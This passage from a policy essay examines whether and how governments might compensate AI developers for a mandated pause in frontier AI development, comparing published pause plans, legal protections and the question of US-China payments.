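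Other opponents see no need for a slowdown. In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a joint one, and noted that Meta had already delayed a model for safety reasons. President Trump is the most vocal opponent of a slowdown, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). He could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Payment would do little to change his mind, because his objection is about American growth and competition with China.

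Smaller developers worry that a freeze would keep the current leaders ahead permanently. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told WKAR that whoever had the strongest model on the day of a freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes the same complaint about a slowdown that the large companies arrange privately.

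Compensation could make this complaint worse. The flat rate per idle training computer outlined above would pay the most to the companies with the most computers. A small developer would get a small cheque and remain six months behind. Amodei's law would handle smaller companies better because it would apply only to frontier developers, so the others could keep working until they reached the frontier.

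### The bailout objection

Paying the developers would look like a bailout. Under the outline above, up to $10 billion would go to two companies each worth more than a trillion dollars.

The bank rescue of 2008 suggests how long such an impression can last. The House of Representatives voted down the first version of the Troubled Asset Relief Program, then passed another four days later, after share prices had collapsed. The government eventually spent about $440 billion and lost only about $31 billion of it, and it made a profit on the banks. Even so, the programme's name remained a term of abuse. In March 2009 the insurer AIG, which the government had also rescued, paid $165 million in bonuses. That was tiny next to the rescue, but the House voted 328 to 93 to tax bonuses at rescued firms at 90%, though the Senate never passed the tax. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in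 the world, and a pause scheme that covered any of their salaries would invite the same fight.

Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of limits on AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, asked 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. Of these, 64% thought it should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. No published poll seems to cover whether taxpayers should compensate developers for stopping.

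The June 2026 dispute over public ownership is weak evidence that a promise of payment would struggle to win support. Supporters of Bernie Sanders's plan want money to flow from the AI companies to the public, so they are unlikely to vote to pay the companies. Critics of the plan might be more open to compensation in principle, but many of them don't want a pause.

A government could get something in return for its money. In 2008 the US government took shares in the banks and rights to buy more, which is how it made a profit. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of grants, most of which Intel was already due to receive. For a pause, loans might be easier to defend than gifts, because developers that recovered would repay them and those with plenty of cash wouldn't borrow. But a loan compensates a company much less than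 a payment does, so it would earn less goodwill.

### What rivals would want instead

Suppose a developer loses 10 if everyone pauses, and 50 if it stops while a competitor secretly carries on. If it thinks cheating is 50% likely, its expected loss is 30. If inspections cut that chance to 10%, its expected loss falls to 14. Fully compensating the developer would therefore cost a government more than twice as much without inspections.

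So the cost of compensation depends heavily on how well a pause binds everyone. Nolan cites experts who say the laboratories want neutral, government-backed checks on whether everyone has slowed down.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes one way to provide the checks. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each as work on making models more capable or as something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping companies' capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by about a year, though they are not very confident in the details.

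The scheme would need little or no compensation, like the floor on customer service discussed earlier, and it would produce the records needed to run a payment scheme. A government could build the auditing system first and decide on payment later, once it could see who was losing what.

### Using the power

The official signing the pause order would know that share prices were about to fall. This matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, because ordinary savers can own them. Payment for idle computers would reassure lenders and suppliers, but shareholders could lose many times the amount paid.

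A promise of payment would remove one ground for lawsuits, though probably not one that could stop a pause. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not ordinarily block a government action as a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer's takings claim could therefore cost the Treasury money, but the pause would continue in the meantime. A more serious threat is a lawsuit claiming that the official had no authority or skipped a required step. A claim of this kind ended the pandemic eviction ban. A clearly written law is the best protection against such claims. Payment could help a little if developers had to give up the right to seek a court order against the pause before they could be paid. Germany put a similar condition in its contract with the nuclear operators.

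Before issuing any order, officials might prefer that the companies agree on a pause among themselves, but American antitrust law makes this risky. In September, according to WKAR, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would delay improvements to the subscriptions the consumers pay for. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In June, OpenAI asked in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) for legal certainty that developers may work together on safety.

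The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, already contains models for both kinds of protection that developers might want. It lets the government approve agreements between competitors and gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Medical suppliers used this during the covid-19 pandemic. The Act also protects a company that breaks a contract because it obeyed an order under the Act. In the 1960s McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines because it had given priority to military work for the Vietnam War. In 1976 an appeals court threw out a $24.5 million award to the airline, ruling that the protection covered informal pressure from officials as well as formal orders.

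A pause law could copy both provisions at no cost to the Treasury. The second would leave the loss with customers, who would have reason to object. That provision would also have to be narrow. Amodei argues that complying with AI law should not protect companies from paying for harm they cause through carelessness, and OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors". Neither position conflicts with protecting a developer that fails to deliver a service because the government told it to stop.

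### Keeping a pause in force

Money probably helps most at this stage, because a company that can bear six weeks of losses may go bankrupt after a year of them. Regular payments would keep weaker developers and their suppliers in business and give them less reason to demand an early end to the pause.

A promise of ongoing payment becomes less workable the longer the pause lasts. Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a halt that could last for decades. No legislature would pay for idle computers for thirty years, and the computers would be worthless long before then. A single buyout, like the one for tobacco quotas, would make more sense for a halt of that length, and the companies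 would then have to find other work.

Some developers might come to like a pause if it protected their lead and raised their profits for a while. They could end up lobbying to extend it, and they would not deserve compensation. Pressure to end the pause would then come from the companies trailing them, investors who had bet on growth, and patients hoping for medicines that better AI might find. Payments to developers would reach few of these people.

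### What the published plans offer

The leading plans for a pause focus more on governments than on firms. One of the most detailed is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the US and China move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Existing companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at the level of the most brilliant humans. Other countries receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, and Americans receive a "citizen's dividend".

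The MIRI proposal is stricter. It would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that this "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". They would encourage reluctant countries to join with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions if that failed.

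| Plan | What stops | What developers can still do | What the plan offers, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | Training above a shared ceiling | Train below the ceiling and sell | Wealth and access to AI, for other countries; a dividend for citizens |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and some research | Sell existing models | Security and infrastructure, for states that join |
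| Larsen and Dean | Most work on making models more capable | Sell, and do safety research | More computing for customers |
| Amodei | Models that a regulator finds too dangerous | Everything else | The same rules for all frontier developers |
| OpenAI | Nothing directly, since testers could not block a release | Everything | Legal certainty for joint safety work |

None of the offers in the table would pay cash to a halted developer. This may be an oversight, but there are reasonable explanations. Several of the plans let companies keep selling, which is the cheapest form of relief. MIRI thinks human extinction is likely without a halt, so it has little reason to focus on costs such as Anthropic's lease payments. The companies' own proposals would let them keep working most of the time.

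### Who would pay whom if the US and China both paused

Each government would presumably deal with its own companies. The harder question is whether one of them would have to pay the other.

The country in the lead gives up more in a pause. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead", and Alexander writes that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is currently losing. On that reasoning, China should compensate the United States. It could hardly pay in money, but it could accept stricter inspections or make trade concessions.

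China, however, may see no need for such an invasive agreement. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, estimates that the US leads by perhaps eight months in AI models but trails in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, which might make China confident enough to decline. The US would then have to offer something to bring it in. A member of the scenario's team replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the US would become keener. The side that wants the pause more will probably end up paying for it, and which side that is could change within a year.

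The most obvious American offer would be chips, since US export controls keep the best ones out of China. The controls would be less necessary if inspectors could see what every Chinese data centre was doing. But Amodei and many members of Congress want to keep them, and a president who traded them away would lose some of the support that a pause needs at home. AI Futures Project suggests starting with domestic limits, which would also slow China a little because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy. Starting there would postpone the question of payment between countries and leave American developers bearing the whole cost in the meantime.

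Governments have paid foreign factories to stop production before. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to end its production of CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, over about ten years. But CFCs were a cheap product with substitutes already on sale, and nobody thought that making the most of them would let a country dominate the world.

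Other countries would bear losses too. In *AI 2040*, the US and China tell the few companies that make advanced chips to sell only to licensed customers. If a pause cut orders to the most important of these companies, Taiwan's TSMC, it would lose money because of an agreement Taiwan had no part in negotiating, over a danger TSMC's customers had created. It would be in much the same position as an airline with a grounded 737 MAX, except that it would have to seek compensation from two foreign governments.
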